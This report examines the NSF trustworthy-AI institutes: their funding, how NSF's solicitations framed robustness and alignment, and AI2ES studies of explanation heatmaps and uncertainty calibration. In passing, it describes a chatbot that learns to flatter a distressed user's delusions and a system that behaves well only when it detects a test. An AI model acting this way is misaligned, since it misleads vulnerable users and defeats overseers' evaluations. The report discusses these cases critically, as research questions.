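# The NSF's Trustworthy-AI Research Institutes: What They Were Asked to Study and What They Produced

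## What are the trustworthy-AI institutes, and how can a piece of research be credited to one?

The National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes are groups of American universities, and each group works on one area of AI for about five years. Most of the money comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal government's main civilian funder of basic AI research. A typical institute has a lead university, several partners and a budget of up to about $20 million. NSF announced the first seven in 2020, and by July 2025 there were 29. Most apply AI to another field, such as farming, chemistry or school teaching.

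Four institutes have mandates that centre on security or on whether people can rely on AI systems. AI2ES, the NSF AI Institute for Research on Trustworthy AI in Weather, Climate, and Coastal Oceanography, started in 2020. TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, and ACTION, the AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation, both started in 2023. ARIA, the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants, started in October 2025 and is unrelated to the British research agency with the same initials. Assessing what NSF got for its money from these four requires a rule for deciding which papers to credit to them.

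### Who pays, and on what terms

The idea for the institutes came from researchers. In 2018 and 2019, the Computing Community Consortium, which helps American computer scientists agree on long-range goals, brought together more than 100 of them to write a 20-year roadmap for AI. Among other things, they recommended a set of national, multi-university research centers. Wright (2020), in *NSF Advances Artificial Intelligence Research with New Nationwide Institutes*, gives this history alongside NSF's first announcement.

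NSF picks the institutes by competition. It publishes a solicitation, a call for proposals that sets the themes an institute may address, and the winners sign a cooperative agreement. US law distinguishes this from an ordinary grant because the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work. In its first solicitation, NSF planned to fund one to six institutes and about eight small planning grants, for a total of $24 million to $124 million. In the second, it planned to fund about eight institutes for $128 million to $160 million, or $16 million to $20 million each.

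NSF commits that money in instalments. According to HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a commercial copy of the federal award record, the government had committed $2.25 million to TRAILS at the start and $17.19 million by September 2025. It had committed $8.28 million to ACTION as of August 2024, according to HigherGov's *AI Institute for Agent-Based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation*, and $4 million to ARIA at the start, according to HigherGov's *AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA)*. The $20 million in the press releases is therefore a five-year plan that depends on Congress continuing to appropriate the funds.

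Other agencies and companies provide part of the funding. The departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and Transportation joined NSF as funders in 2020. The Department of Defense, the Department of Education and IBM were among the co-funders in 2023, and Capital One and Intel joined for 2025. ACTION's award record includes $1 million from the account in which NSF holds donations, which is presumably IBM's contribution.

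In the 2020 round NSF put $100 million into five institutes, and the Department of Agriculture put $40 million into two more. Bates (2021), in *Expanding the geography of innovation*, reports $220 million for 11 institutes in 2021, spread over seven research areas, none of which was trustworthy AI. Seven more institutes followed in May 2023, for $140 million. Two more joined in 2024, according to NSF AIVO (2025), the hub that connects the institutes. In July 2025 NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and the hub. Of the five, only ARIA and a materials institute at Cornell were new. The other three were from the 2020 round and received a second award, but AI2ES, also from that round, did not.

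In an article on the program's early results, NSF gave the total investment after the 2023 round as "$500 billion". This must be a slip for $500 million, which is the sum of the 2020, 2021 and 2023 rounds and is consistent with the "close to half a billion dollars" in NSF's announcement of the 2023 awards.

Institute grants are modest once divided among researchers. An institute with $20 million for five years spends about $4 million a year, less than one percent of the $500 million or more that NSF in 2020 reported investing in AI research annually. Split evenly among ACTION's eleven universities, that would give each about $360,000 a year, enough for a few doctoral students and a little of a professor's time. Few laboratories could run on that alone, which is why so many institute papers also acknowledge other funders.

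### The four institutes

NSF's *National AI Research Institutes*, a directory of the awards up to 2023, separates partners that hold a subaward (a share of the institute's money) from outside collaborators such as Google or the National Hurricane Center. The table lists the subaward holders for the three older institutes and, for ARIA, the research team that Brown University (2025) announced. AI2ES's planned term ended in 2025, and FedScoop reported that it then had another year to spend the rest of the original award.

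| Institute | Theme or subject | Lead university | Partners | Co-funders | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2ES | Trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coastal oceans | Oklahoma | Central Michigan; Colorado State; Del Mar College; North Carolina State; Texas A&M–Corpus Christi; Albany; University Corporation for Atmospheric Research; Washington | None named for this institute | 2020 to 2025, plus one year |
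| TRAILS | Trustworthy AI | Maryland | Cornell; George Washington; Morgan State | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | June 2023 to May 2028 |
| ACTION | Intelligent agents for next-generation cybersecurity | California, Santa Barbara | Georgia Tech; UC Berkeley; Norfolk State; Purdue; Rutgers; Chicago; Illinois Chicago; Illinois Urbana-Champaign; Virginia; Washington | Department of Homeland Security; IBM | June 2023 to May 2028 |
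| ARIA | AI assistants, with mental and behavioral health as the test case | Brown | Colby; Dartmouth; New York University; Carnegie Mellon; UC Berkeley; UC San Diego; New Mexico; Santa Fe Institute; Data and Society | Capital One ($1 million) | October 2025 to September 2030 |

AI2ES belongs on the list for its research as well as its name. Its award abstract, which Grantome reproduces, commits it to work on interpreting models, measuring their uncertainty, "robustness with adversarial data", and what makes professional forecasters trust an AI method. TRAILS has the most direct mandate of the four, ranging from algorithm design to AI governance. Alignment is one of ARIA's three research pillars, and the institute promises to "establish precise definitions for what it means to be aligned".

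ACTION is the least obvious member because it mainly uses AI as a tool to protect computer networks. It aims to build AI agents that help people find weaknesses in those networks and detect and repel attacks. It still belongs in the group because its agents have to cope with adversaries who change their methods, and because software that acts on its own in live security operations raises the question of how far people can rely on it.

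In its announcement of the 2023 round, NSF said the new institutes would advance research "that promotes ethical and trustworthy AI systems and technologies", along with work on cybersecurity, climate, the brain, education and public health. But it grouped the seven institutes under six themes and listed only TRAILS under "Trustworthy AI". Of the other six awards, two went to education and one each to agriculture and forestry, neuroscience, decision making, and cybersecurity. Counting the whole $140 million as spending on trustworthy AI therefore overstates the sum for that theme about sevenfold.

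Several institutes are borderline cases. The closest to qualifying is the AI Institute for Societal Decision Making at Carnegie Mellon University, also from 2023, which works on disaster management and public health. NSF says it helps officials make decisions that are "data driven, robust, agile, resource efficient and trustworthy". Trustworthiness is only one of the five qualities listed, and it describes the decisions rather than the AI. The institute also lists AI2ES as a collaborator, so some of their work may overlap. The Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning at the University of Texas studies robust statistics and bias in image reconstruction, and the Institute for Dynamic Systems at the University of Washington promises solutions that are "ethical, robust and reliable". If a phrase like this were enough to qualify an institute, much of the program would be included.

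Because this report leaves these institutes out, its conclusions about AI2ES, TRAILS, ACTION and ARIA don't apply to everything NSF funded in the area. Good research on robustness may well have come from Texas, for example.

### Trustworthiness, robustness, alignment and catastrophic risk

Trustworthy AI is AI with properties that justify relying on it. NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards, agreed to help TRAILS measure these properties. George Washington University's *GW to Co-Lead a New $20 million NSF AI Institute* (2023) lists them as safety, fairness, privacy, transparency, explainability, accountability, accuracy and reliability. A tornado model has some of these properties if tornadoes follow about three in ten of its 30 percent forecasts, and if the forecaster can find out which features of the storm produced that number. People's trust in a system may not match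 its trustworthiness, since a forecaster can believe a bad model or ignore a good one. One aim of the founders of TRAILS was to bring people's trust into line with what the systems deserve.

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual, noisy or designed to make it fail. For example, a car's camera is robust to stickers on a stop sign if it still recognises the sign.

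Alignment is whether an AI system pursues what its developers, users or society intend. A company might train a chatbot on users' ratings to make it helpful, but if users rate agreement highly, the chatbot may learn to agree with a distressed person's delusions. Ellie Pavlick, the computer scientist who leads ARIA, has named safeguards against such responses as one of the institute's early goals. She also uses "alignment" more broadly, for the question of how to build technology that is good for society.

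Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. For example, a small group could misuse an AI model to get the knowledge it lacked to make a biological weapon.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. A chatbot may withstand every hostile input and still pursue the wrong aim, and making a credit model fair and explainable does not affect the risk of biological weapons. But the properties are sometimes connected. Attackers use carefully built inputs to get past the safeguards of language models, so a paper on robustness can matter for misuse even if its authors never mention catastrophe. How much a paper matters for the larger risks therefore depends on what its authors tested, and can't be judged from the institute's label alone.

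### The funding-note rule

Researchers who publish with NSF money have to acknowledge it. Nevada EPSCoR's *NSF Acknowledgement and Disclaimer 2026* (2026), a guide for members of an NSF project in Nevada, gives two versions of the wording, which say either that NSF supported the work under a numbered award or that it did so "in part". A paper can therefore be counted as institute work if this acknowledgement, or funding note, names the institute or its award number.

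The award numbers are 2019758 for AI2ES, 2229885 for TRAILS, 2229876 for ACTION and 2433429 for ARIA. Federal award records list the last three, and the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health at Dartmouth, an ARIA partner, gives the same number for ARIA. Authors often put letters in front, such as IIS for NSF's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, so a search works best with the digits alone. Under this rule, press releases are evidence of what an institute claims for itself but do not count as research, and the "$500 billion" slip shows how lightly people check them.

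*AI2ES* (McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues, 2024) is an introduction to the weather institute by its own leaders, and it plainly counts as the institute's work. Its printed funding line names a single award, ICER-2019758, but a catalogue record for the article adds a second NSF award, 2324008. The listed affiliations also include the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which has its own long-standing NSF support, and The Weather Company, then a business of IBM. The funding line does not show how much of those contributors' time the institute paid for.

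A work with several declared funders shows the rule's limits better. Yeke, Yu and colleagues made a poster for ACTION about a staged cyberattack in which the attacker blows up a power plant, moves on to an aqueduct and makes a water tank overflow. Their funding note names award IIS-2229876 and adds that the funds came in part from NSF, the Department of Homeland Security and IBM. The rule correctly assigns the poster to ACTION because the researchers publicly attribute support for the work to the institute's award, but the note also shows that money from a security agency and a company reached the project.

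The note does not show how much each funder contributed or whether any of them influenced the choice of problem. IBM may have covered a large or small part of the project, and the award may have paid for a student's whole year or for some computing time. Researchers with several grants commonly list every grant that supported any of the authors, so a paper can list an institute's award number even if most of the effort came from elsewhere.

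The main limit of a funding note is that it cannot show whether the work would have been done without the funding. For example, one of the best-known applications from the weather institute, AI2ES, concerns sea turtles in the Laguna Madre, a shallow lagoon on the Texas coast. When a strong cold front arrives, the water can cool so quickly that the turtles become too lethargic to swim. AI2ES helped introduce a system that forecasts these events up to 120 hours ahead, which gives agencies time to prepare rescues and ships time to stop. But the institute's director, Amy McGovern, told NSF that Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi "had been working on this for years" and that her institute was able to improve the models. Some version of the forecast would therefore probably have existed without AI2ES. Measuring the institute's improvement would require running the older models on the same winters.

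For most papers no such comparison exists, which leaves weaker clues such as dates and the make-up of the team. A paper finished in the summer of 2023 can owe little to TRAILS or ACTION, even if its funding note names them, because their awards began on 1 June of that year. The ACTION poster has authors from Purdue, Santa Barbara and Georgia Tech, which is the sort of joint work an institute exists to create, but security researchers at different universities also write together without one. McGovern's claim that the money made a new kind of collaboration possible is more persuasive for AI2ES, because meteorologists, computer scientists and specialists in risk communication have fewer occasions to share a project, though she also has the most reason to make that claim.

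The rule also misses relevant work. Authors sometimes forget to acknowledge awards, and a student whom an institute trained may do her best work years later with other funding. A count of papers by funding note can therefore overstate or understate what an institute brought about, but other readers can repeat it.

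## What did NSF ask these institutes to study?

NSF published four solicitations relevant to the four institutes between October 2019 and August 2023. It funded AI2ES under the first, TRAILS and ACTION under the third, and ARIA under the fourth. Applicants had to make at least one of the listed themes the main focus of their proposal, so a team could win only by proposing work that fit a theme's wording. NSF's wording for trustworthy AI changed a good deal over this period.

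### Trustworthy AI in 2019, and its absence in 2020

NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019) listed trustworthy AI first among six themes. The stated motive was economic. NSF expected people to adopt AI faster if they trusted it. It said people should be able to trust a system to work reliably, explain its conclusions, protect the privacy of the people whose data it learned from, and avoid socially harmful bias.

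On reliability, NSF wanted researchers to go far beyond reporting a model's score on a set of test problems. For mission-critical uses, it suggested formal guarantees, meaning mathematical proofs that limit how bad a system's answer could be and how long it could take. For example, software that routes ambulances might need a proof that it always returns a usable route within two seconds. Where some error is tolerable, a probabilistic guarantee would be enough, but for safety-critical uses NSF wanted researchers to state exactly what kind of guarantee they were giving. An algorithm that copes with random noise may still fail when an attacker chooses the inputs, so NSF also asked for ways to detect malicious inputs, to find the features of a model that attackers could exploit, and to verify robustness by proof as well as by experiment.

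The other three aspects were explanation, privacy and bias. Explanations had to convey how confident the system was and help developers find errors. NSF named existing privacy techniques, such as differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise so that nobody can infer one person's record from the results, and said much work remained. On bias, it asked which definitions of fairness a system can satisfy in a given setting and which are provably impossible. It also wanted any institute under this theme to study governance and ethics alongside the technology. None of the six themes concerned weather, which helps explain why AI2ES is a trustworthy-AI institute that works on weather rather than simply a weather institute.

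Ten months later, NSF dropped the theme. *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2020) has eight themes, of which only education and agriculture carried over from the first round. Parts of the old theme appeared under other headings. Under human-AI collaboration, which Amazon and Google helped to fund, NSF asked for systems that learn people's goals and preferences as they work together, and it included "lack of deception" in a list of principles. Under dynamic systems, which covers areas such as power grids and medical devices, it asked for better ways to verify robustness and warned that failures could cause significant human and economic losses. But nobody could apply with trustworthiness as the main subject. NSF had said in 2019 that later rounds might have different themes, so the change doesn't necessarily mean it had lost interest.

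### The 2021 version

NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021) included the theme again. Applicants now had to address the foundations of trust, the building of trustworthy systems, and ethical and societal considerations, and combine all three in one framework.

The first dimension is what makes an AI system trustworthy. NSF pointed out that we trust cars and electric lighting because they are predictable, meet measurable standards and fail in familiar ways. It expected trust in AI to be harder to establish, especially as researchers pursue "general (a.k.a. strong) AI", roughly systems that can learn and think across as wide a range of problems as people can. NSF wrote that the requirements for trusting such systems "begin to resemble our requirements for trusting other humans". People would want to know that a system acts in their interests, obeys the law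 and takes their values into account.

This comes close to describing alignment, though NSF didn't use the word. But NSF mentioned general AI only to explain why trust is a complicated idea. It did not ask applicants to study general AI or what might happen if such a system had the wrong aims, and reviewers probably would not have penalized a team that ignored the sentence.

For the second dimension, NSF wanted systems that estimate their own competence in each situation, recognise when they lack the expertise to succeed and tell users in good time. The systems also had to withstand unexpected events and data "designed to fool the system", and recover when conditions change. The third dimension is about the people a system affects. NSF noted that a single system may serve groups with very different beliefs and traditions, and wanted social scientists to help design such systems.

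The later text gave robustness against attackers only part of a sentence, although it had been a research agenda in 2019. NSF still welcomed formal methods but no longer mentioned worst-case guarantees. Privacy, one of four headings in 2019, was now an item in a list of topics. NSF focused more on people, asking who was on the development team, whether the affected groups had a say, and whether users actually trusted the system. A team that wanted to spend five years proving things about neural networks would have fit the first round better. The later text suited a consortium of computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists, and TRAILS won with a consortium of this kind.

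NIST was to be a research partner as well as a funder. NSF wanted the institute to play a major role in developing measures, benchmarks, certification methods and testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out a system before people rely on it. NIST also hoped for help with data sets, "grand challenge" problems for the field, and advice on how to buy and deploy AI. This was the most concrete request in the theme, and outsiders can check the results by looking at which benchmarks and testbeds now exist. The eight properties in George Washington University's announcement of TRAILS, from safety to reliability, also came from NSF, in the same order. NSF had described them as topics researchers were already working on, and had strongly encouraged applicants to break new ground.

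### What the cybersecurity theme left out

In the same 2021 solicitation, NSF asked for a cybersecurity institute that would prepare for a future in which attackers and defenders both use AI. The institute would study agents, which are AI systems that reason and act with some autonomy among many people and other machines. The agents were to model what each side in an attack does, believes and wants, so that defenders could recognise a plan from incomplete evidence and respond to it. NSF's examples of responses range from automatic software patches to "strategic counterattacks". NSF also wanted the agents to work under human supervision and handle their own mistakes.

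NSF then warned that proposals mainly about "general work in adversarial ML/AI" were unlikely to fit the call. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can fool or corrupt machine-learning models, and how to stop them. The warning covered, for example, an institute devoted to why tiny changes to a picture mislead an image classifier, or to a defence that would protect any neural network. NSF gave this warning because it wanted new fundamental work on reasoning and agency. It gave the same warning about proposals that would mainly apply existing methods to security problems, or that combined unconnected projects.

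NSF still welcomed adversarial research on the institute's own agents. Suppose a hacker slips false entries into a company's network logs until the detection system learns to treat the hacker's traffic as normal. A defence against this would fit the theme, because the model under attack is part of a security agent. NSF listed other attacks of this kind, such as misleading an agent about how confident it should be or triggering a response that seriously harms the defender.

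So in the 2021 round, an institute could not easily make adversarial robustness in general its main subject, because the topic was outside the cybersecurity theme and a small part of the trustworthy AI theme. This matters for the larger risks because many attacks on language models' safeguards have nothing to do with network defence. The warning applied only to a proposal's main focus, so a funded team could still write individual papers on the subject.

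### Grounding, instructibility and alignment

NSF first made alignment a requirement in *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), under a theme called "Strengthening AI". By then companies were putting large models into wide use, and NSF observed that these systems were impressive but not always reliable. It described a range from narrow AI, which does particular tasks very well but is brittle and easy to manipulate, to strong AI, which nobody had yet demonstrated and which would learn and think as adeptly as people do. NSF wanted to combine the performance of narrow AI with the adaptability of strong AI, and it required each institute to make progress on three goals.

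Grounding means that a system understands the concepts it works with and can show how its outputs depend on them. A chatbot might give the correct dose of a medicine when the patient's weight is in kilograms but a dangerous one when it is in pounds. A grounded system would get both right because it has a working concept of a dose. NSF also expected grounding to make systems more robust to surprises and malicious manipulation.

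Instructibility is a system's ability to change its behaviour appropriately in response to explicit feedback, including from non-experts. If a nurse tells a scheduling assistant never to schedule a morning shift right after a night shift, the assistant should apply the rule from then on, including to staff she didn't mention. NSF wanted experimental proof that systems could do this. It also suggested reversing the process, so that a system that learns well from instruction could become better at teaching people or explaining its advice.

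The third goal, alignment, is how well a system's operations fit the objective truths of its field, the expectations of society and the intentions of people. Applicants had to include "rigorous plans to evaluate this capability", but NSF let them choose the tests. NSF also didn't rank the three standards, which can conflict, for example when a user wants an assistant to confirm a false belief about vaccines. Because truth is one of the standards, a system that makes up facts counts as misaligned under this definition, even if nobody would say it was pursuing a wrong aim.

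Judging alignment by a system's operations makes it measurable and is a sensible place to start for today's assistants. It is less useful for the problem that most worries people who study loss of control. A system that behaved well only because it had detected a test would pass if judged by its behaviour in that test. A rigorous plan might account for this, for example by checking whether the system behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching, but NSF did not ask for this.

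NSF's view of general AI also changed. In 2021 it treated generality as something that makes trust harder to establish, but in 2023 it presented generality partly as a solution, saying that strong systems "in principle would be more robust" in situations where narrow ones fail. That may be true of robustness, but a more capable system with the wrong goal can do more damage than a brittle one. NSF still wanted future systems to stay "well-aligned with society's intended uses".

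NSF also discouraged proposals that relied mainly on bigger models and more data. It would not regard them as responsive unless the team had compelling grounds to expect a breakthrough. No university consortium could have competed with the large companies at that on an institute's budget anyway. NSF mentioned hybrids of neural networks and symbolic reasoning as one alternative.

### How the texts compare

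In the table, "named" means NSF used the word or a form of it within the theme, and "implied" means NSF described the problem in other terms.

| Solicitation and theme | Resulting institute | Robustness | Alignment | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (NSF 20-503): trustworthy AI | AI2ES | Named, with proofs and defence against attack | Implied, in the rules against harmful bias | Omitted |
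| 2020 (NSF 20-604): human-AI collaboration; dynamic systems | None of the four | Named | Implied: systems should learn people's goals | Implied at most, in the losses from failed engineering systems |
| 2021 (NSF 22-502): trustworthy AI | TRAILS | Named | Implied: systems should act in people's interests | Omitted, despite the remark on general AI |
| 2021 (NSF 22-502): cybersecurity | ACTION | Implied, for the institute's own agents | Implied: agents should work under human supervision | Implied, in coordinated attacks by adversaries who use AI |
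| 2023 (NSF 23-610): strengthening AI | ARIA | Named | Named, as a required goal | Omitted |

NSF named robustness in most of these themes and made alignment an explicit goal in the last, but it never named catastrophic risk. It came closest in the cybersecurity theme, where it described sophisticated adversaries attacking many systems at once. In the introduction to all four solicitations, NSF wrote that AI's growing capabilities make it critical to understand "transparency, security, and control", and it listed AI safety among the relevant research areas. An applicant who wanted to study large-scale risks could have quoted those lines, but they would have been weak support for a $20 million proposal.

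### How NSF chose the winners

In the first two rounds, teams submitted full proposals directly. In 2021 NSF added a preliminary stage, partly to save work for teams with little chance. Each team described its planned research in no more than six pages, and NSF then encouraged or discouraged a full proposal. Discouraged teams could still submit one. A full proposal had up to 25 pages on the team's research, training, partnerships and management. A panel of outside experts reviewed the full proposals, and NSF could then invite the strongest teams to a reverse site visit, where applicants go to the reviewers instead of hosting them at the university. In these rounds, the applicants presented by video call.

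Reviewers used the two criteria that apply to all NSF proposals, the potential to advance knowledge and to benefit society. For the institutes, NSF added three more: advancing fundamental AI, doing useful research in a field of application, and having a lasting effect through training and partnerships. No criterion specifically concerned how much a project would reduce the risks from AI, though reviewers could credit that as a benefit to society.

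NSF's funding partners had a say near the end of the selection process. Federal partners could observe the reviews, while companies could only be shown the finalists' proposals and the anonymous reviews. NSF considered the companies' views before making its own decision. Under the 2021 terms, IBM was to receive a free, non-exclusive licence to inventions from the cybersecurity institute. Under the 2023 terms, applicants to the Strengthening AI theme could state in advance that they would refuse money from a particular partner, and the possible partners included the Department of Defense.

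The process was slow. NSF published the first solicitation on 8 October 2021, took preliminary proposals in January 2022 and full ones in May, scheduled reverse site visits for the following winter, and planned for work to begin in June 2023. TRAILS and ACTION started on time, almost 20 months after the solicitation was published. ARIA took longer. NSF published its solicitation in August 2023 and planned for work to begin in June 2025, but the institute started in October 2025. Its award runs to 2030, seven years after NSF published the solicitation that set its mandate. NSF had expected to make at least two awards for Strengthening AI, but ARIA was the only new institute on that subject in its July 2025 announcement.

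### The requirement of an application domain

Every institute also had to do what NSF calls use-inspired research, which develops new AI methods by working on the problems of a particular field. NSF distinguishes it from applied research, where a team might only run an existing method on new data. Ideally, forecasters need a model that can estimate its own uncertainty, computer scientists develop one, and the method also proves useful in medicine. In 2021 NSF said it was critical for proposals to explain how the field would reveal needs in fundamental AI and how the resulting advances would help the field. Proposals on trustworthy AI had to include at least one domain where AI significantly affects people.

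This requirement varied in strictness. In its 2019 theme on the foundations of machine learning, NSF put general questions first and asked researchers to study use cases only where these led to general results. In 2023 it allowed any field for Strengthening AI and favoured techniques that would work in many fields. Its examples included non-clinical aspects of mental health, which is close to the test case ARIA chose.

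Working in a specific domain can steer an institute away from general safety questions. Some of its money and staff positions go to domain experts, since a weather institute has to pay meteorologists and a health institute has to pay psychologists. The domain also limits which failures researchers see. A tornado model doesn't pursue goals or recognize when it is being tested, so a team working with forecasters will encounter miscalibrated probabilities and confusing explanations, but never a model that deceives its supervisors. The question of how people can oversee systems more capable than themselves belongs to no established field and has no obvious partner agency. Partners also generally want a tool they can use. NSF justified trustworthy AI by the faster adoption it would bring, which gave institutes more reason to make systems fit for use than to identify those that should not be used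 at all.

The requirement also has advantages for safety research. Weather forecasts can be checked against the actual weather every day, whereas researchers who study hypothetical future systems often have nothing to check their results against. Working with real users also reveals problems that laboratory tests would miss. Some domains, such as network defence and mental health, directly raise general safety questions. Institutes could therefore work on those questions under the requirement, but they had to find a field that raised them.

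## What did the weather institute, AI2ES, learn about trust, explanation and uncertainty?

AI2ES treated trustworthy AI as a problem for social scientists as well as programmers. Computer scientists and atmospheric scientists built and tested its models, while a risk communication team, mostly from the National Center for Atmospheric Research and the University of Washington, studied how forecasters judge such models. This was one response to the 2019 theme, in which NSF asked for systems that explain their conclusions and convey how confident they are.

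Weather forecasting is a good place to study trust because the outcome is soon known, so researchers can compare a model's record with how far forecasters trust it. By contrast, a bank that refuses a loan because of a model's prediction never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Forecasting's advantage is weaker for rare events, since a forecast office may wait years for enough tornadoes to judge a tornado model.

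### Checking explanations against a known answer

A neural network makes predictions using thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, which nobody can read as a line of reasoning. Explanation methods try to show how much each part of the input mattered, often with a coloured heatmap. Geoscientists commonly judged these maps by whether they made physical sense. If a network predicted a wet winter in California and the heatmap highlighted the tropical Pacific, a climatologist would find that convincing because El Niño develops there, but the network might have relied on something else.

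Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, got around this by inventing a climate whose workings they knew. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points, and gave the points the correlations found in real ocean data. For each map they computed an output y, which stood for the climate of some region:

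y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Here x₁ is how far the first point is above or below its normal temperature, and C₁ is the rule that converts this into a contribution. Each point has its own rule, a line through zero that bends at several temperatures, so unusual warmth can have a stronger effect than equally unusual cold. Because the formula only adds up the contributions, the researchers know each point's true share of the total.

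A made-up example with three points shows how explanation methods can go wrong. Point A is 1 degree warmer than normal. Its rule adds 1 unit per degree for the first half degree and 3 units per degree after that, so it contributes 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 units. Point B is half a degree colder than normal and its rule adds 2 units per degree, so it contributes −1 unit. Point C is at its normal temperature and contributes nothing, though each degree of warming there would add 4 units.

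| Point | True contribution | Gradient | Input × Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with the truth | 1 | 0.33 | 0.996 | 1 |

The Gradient method measures how much the output would change if a point warmed slightly, so it ranks C first even though C contributed nothing. Input × Gradient multiplies that slope by the point's departure from normal. This gives the right values for B and C but overstates A, because the slope there was gentler for the first half degree. Integrated Gradients instead uses the average slope between the normal and actual temperatures, which gives the right answer here.

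Mamalakis and his colleagues trained a network on 900,000 of the maps and explained its predictions for the other 100,000. The network accounted for 99 percent of the variation in y, compared with 65 percent for a linear regression. Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and two other methods produced heatmaps whose correlation with the truth averaged about 0.8. Plain gradients scored close to zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the prediction back through the network and divides it among the neurons. One popular variant of it could not separate positive from negative effects. In one example, it showed the whole Atlantic raising the output when the Atlantic was lowering it.

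Gradients are still useful despite the near-zero score. They show how the output would change if the input changed a little, but it is a mistake to read them as a list of causes. The score of 0.8 also needs careful interpretation, because the answer key describes the formula, not the network. Neighbouring patches of ocean warm and cool together, so a network could attribute one patch's effect to its neighbour and still predict almost perfectly. Some of the gap between 0.8 and 1 may therefore come from what the network learned rather than from a fault in the explanation. When Mamalakis and colleagues applied Input × Gradient to the linear regression, which had learned the formula less well, the average correlation fell to about 0.55.

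Some of the same methods scored lower on convolutional networks, which pick out shapes in images. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained one to decide whether circles or squares covered more of a picture, and its accuracy was over 99 percent. Every pixel of the shape that covers more counts toward the answer and every pixel of the other shape counts against it, so the correct explanation is again known. In their worked examples, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients scored only 0.5 to 0.6. A composite form of relevance propagation, which the first study had not tested, scored highest, at 0.8 to 0.9, and the variant that confuses signs scored 0.1 to 0.2.

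The researchers then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer so that its predictions stayed exactly the same. A good explanation should have stayed the same too, but several methods, including the composite one that had just scored highest, now highlighted only the outlines of the shapes. These methods multiply by the input value, which was now zero inside the shapes, so they assigned the interiors no importance. A geoscientist could cause the same problem by converting temperatures from Kelvin to Celsius.

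Mamalakis and his co-authors also tried the methods on simulated weather maps, where a network had to count atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to some coasts. The network chose correctly among three classes 62 percent of the time. The methods gave different explanations for its choices, and several produced little but noise, partly because this network had almost twice as many layers. No correct explanation is known for such a task, so anyone who tried only one method could easily have trusted its heatmap. The advice from both studies is to run several methods and to know how each one tends to fail.

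AI2ES deserves only part of the credit for the first benchmark. The benchmark's funding note lists a different NSF award as support for the work, and only Imme Ebert-Uphoff acknowledges the institute's award.

### Measuring whether a network's uncertainty is right

A forecaster who can't see why a network made a prediction may still find the prediction usable if it comes with a reliable margin of error. A common technique is to have the network predict a range of outcomes instead of a single value. Barnes, Barnes and Gordillo (2021), in *Adding Uncertainty to Neural Network Regression Tasks in the Geosciences*, recommended a simple version to geoscientists. The network outputs, for example, the centre and width of a bell curve, and the width serves as the measure of uncertainty.

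The right shape for the distribution depends on what the network predicts. *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) found that a bell curve describes uncertainty well for daily maximum temperatures but not for precipitation. Its alternative is to predict quantiles, such as the amount of rain that the true total has a 90 percent chance of staying below.

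Whatever the technique, someone has to check that the stated uncertainty is right. Haynes, Lagerquist and colleagues (2023), in *Creating and evaluating uncertainty estimates with neural networks for environmental-science applications*, set out a collection of tests for this. The institute's award supported two of the five authors, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the parent agency of the National Weather Service, supported all five. One of their measures is the spread-skill ratio:

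spread-skill ratio = average stated spread ÷ typical error

The spread is the standard deviation of the network's predicted range. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss. If four temperature forecasts miss by 1, 1, 3 and 5 degrees, the squared misses average 9, so the typical error is 3 degrees. If the network's average spread is 1.5 degrees, the ratio of spread to typical error is 0.5, and the network is overconfident. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a higher one means the network is underconfident.

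Haynes and colleagues applied this to four networks that estimate dewpoint at 256 heights in the atmosphere. Dewpoint is the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense, and how it changes with height helps forecasters anticipate thunderstorms. The researchers compared the estimates with weather-balloon measurements over the central United States. The networks expressed uncertainty in different ways. They all had typical errors of about 5°C, but their ratios were 0.91, 0.98, 0.88 and 0.17.

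The network that scored 0.17 used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off each time and uses the spread of the results as the measure of uncertainty. That spread works out to about 0.8°C on average. If the errors followed a bell curve, a range meant to contain the true dewpoint 95 percent of the time would do so only about a quarter of the time. The four networks were about equally accurate, so accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer one over another.

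The comparison was somewhat unfair to dropout. Uncertainty has two main sources here: the same conditions can lead to different weather, and a network may face conditions unlike any in its training data. Dropout, as the researchers trained it, captures only the second, while the three networks that performed well capture only the first. A ratio of 0.98 on ordinary days therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible margin of error in a record-breaking heatwave. Haynes and her colleagues leave open how to choose test data with enough unfamiliar cases to check this.

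Useless estimates can also score well on the ratio. In the four-forecast example, a network that attached a spread of 3 degrees to every forecast would score a perfect 1, but the spread wouldn't help anyone tell its good forecasts from its bad ones. The researchers therefore added a discard test, which removes the most uncertain forecasts and checks whether the average error falls. In the dewpoint task, the error fell for all four networks, but much less with dropout. Forecasters could use the same idea by ignoring a network whenever its spread exceeds a chosen limit.

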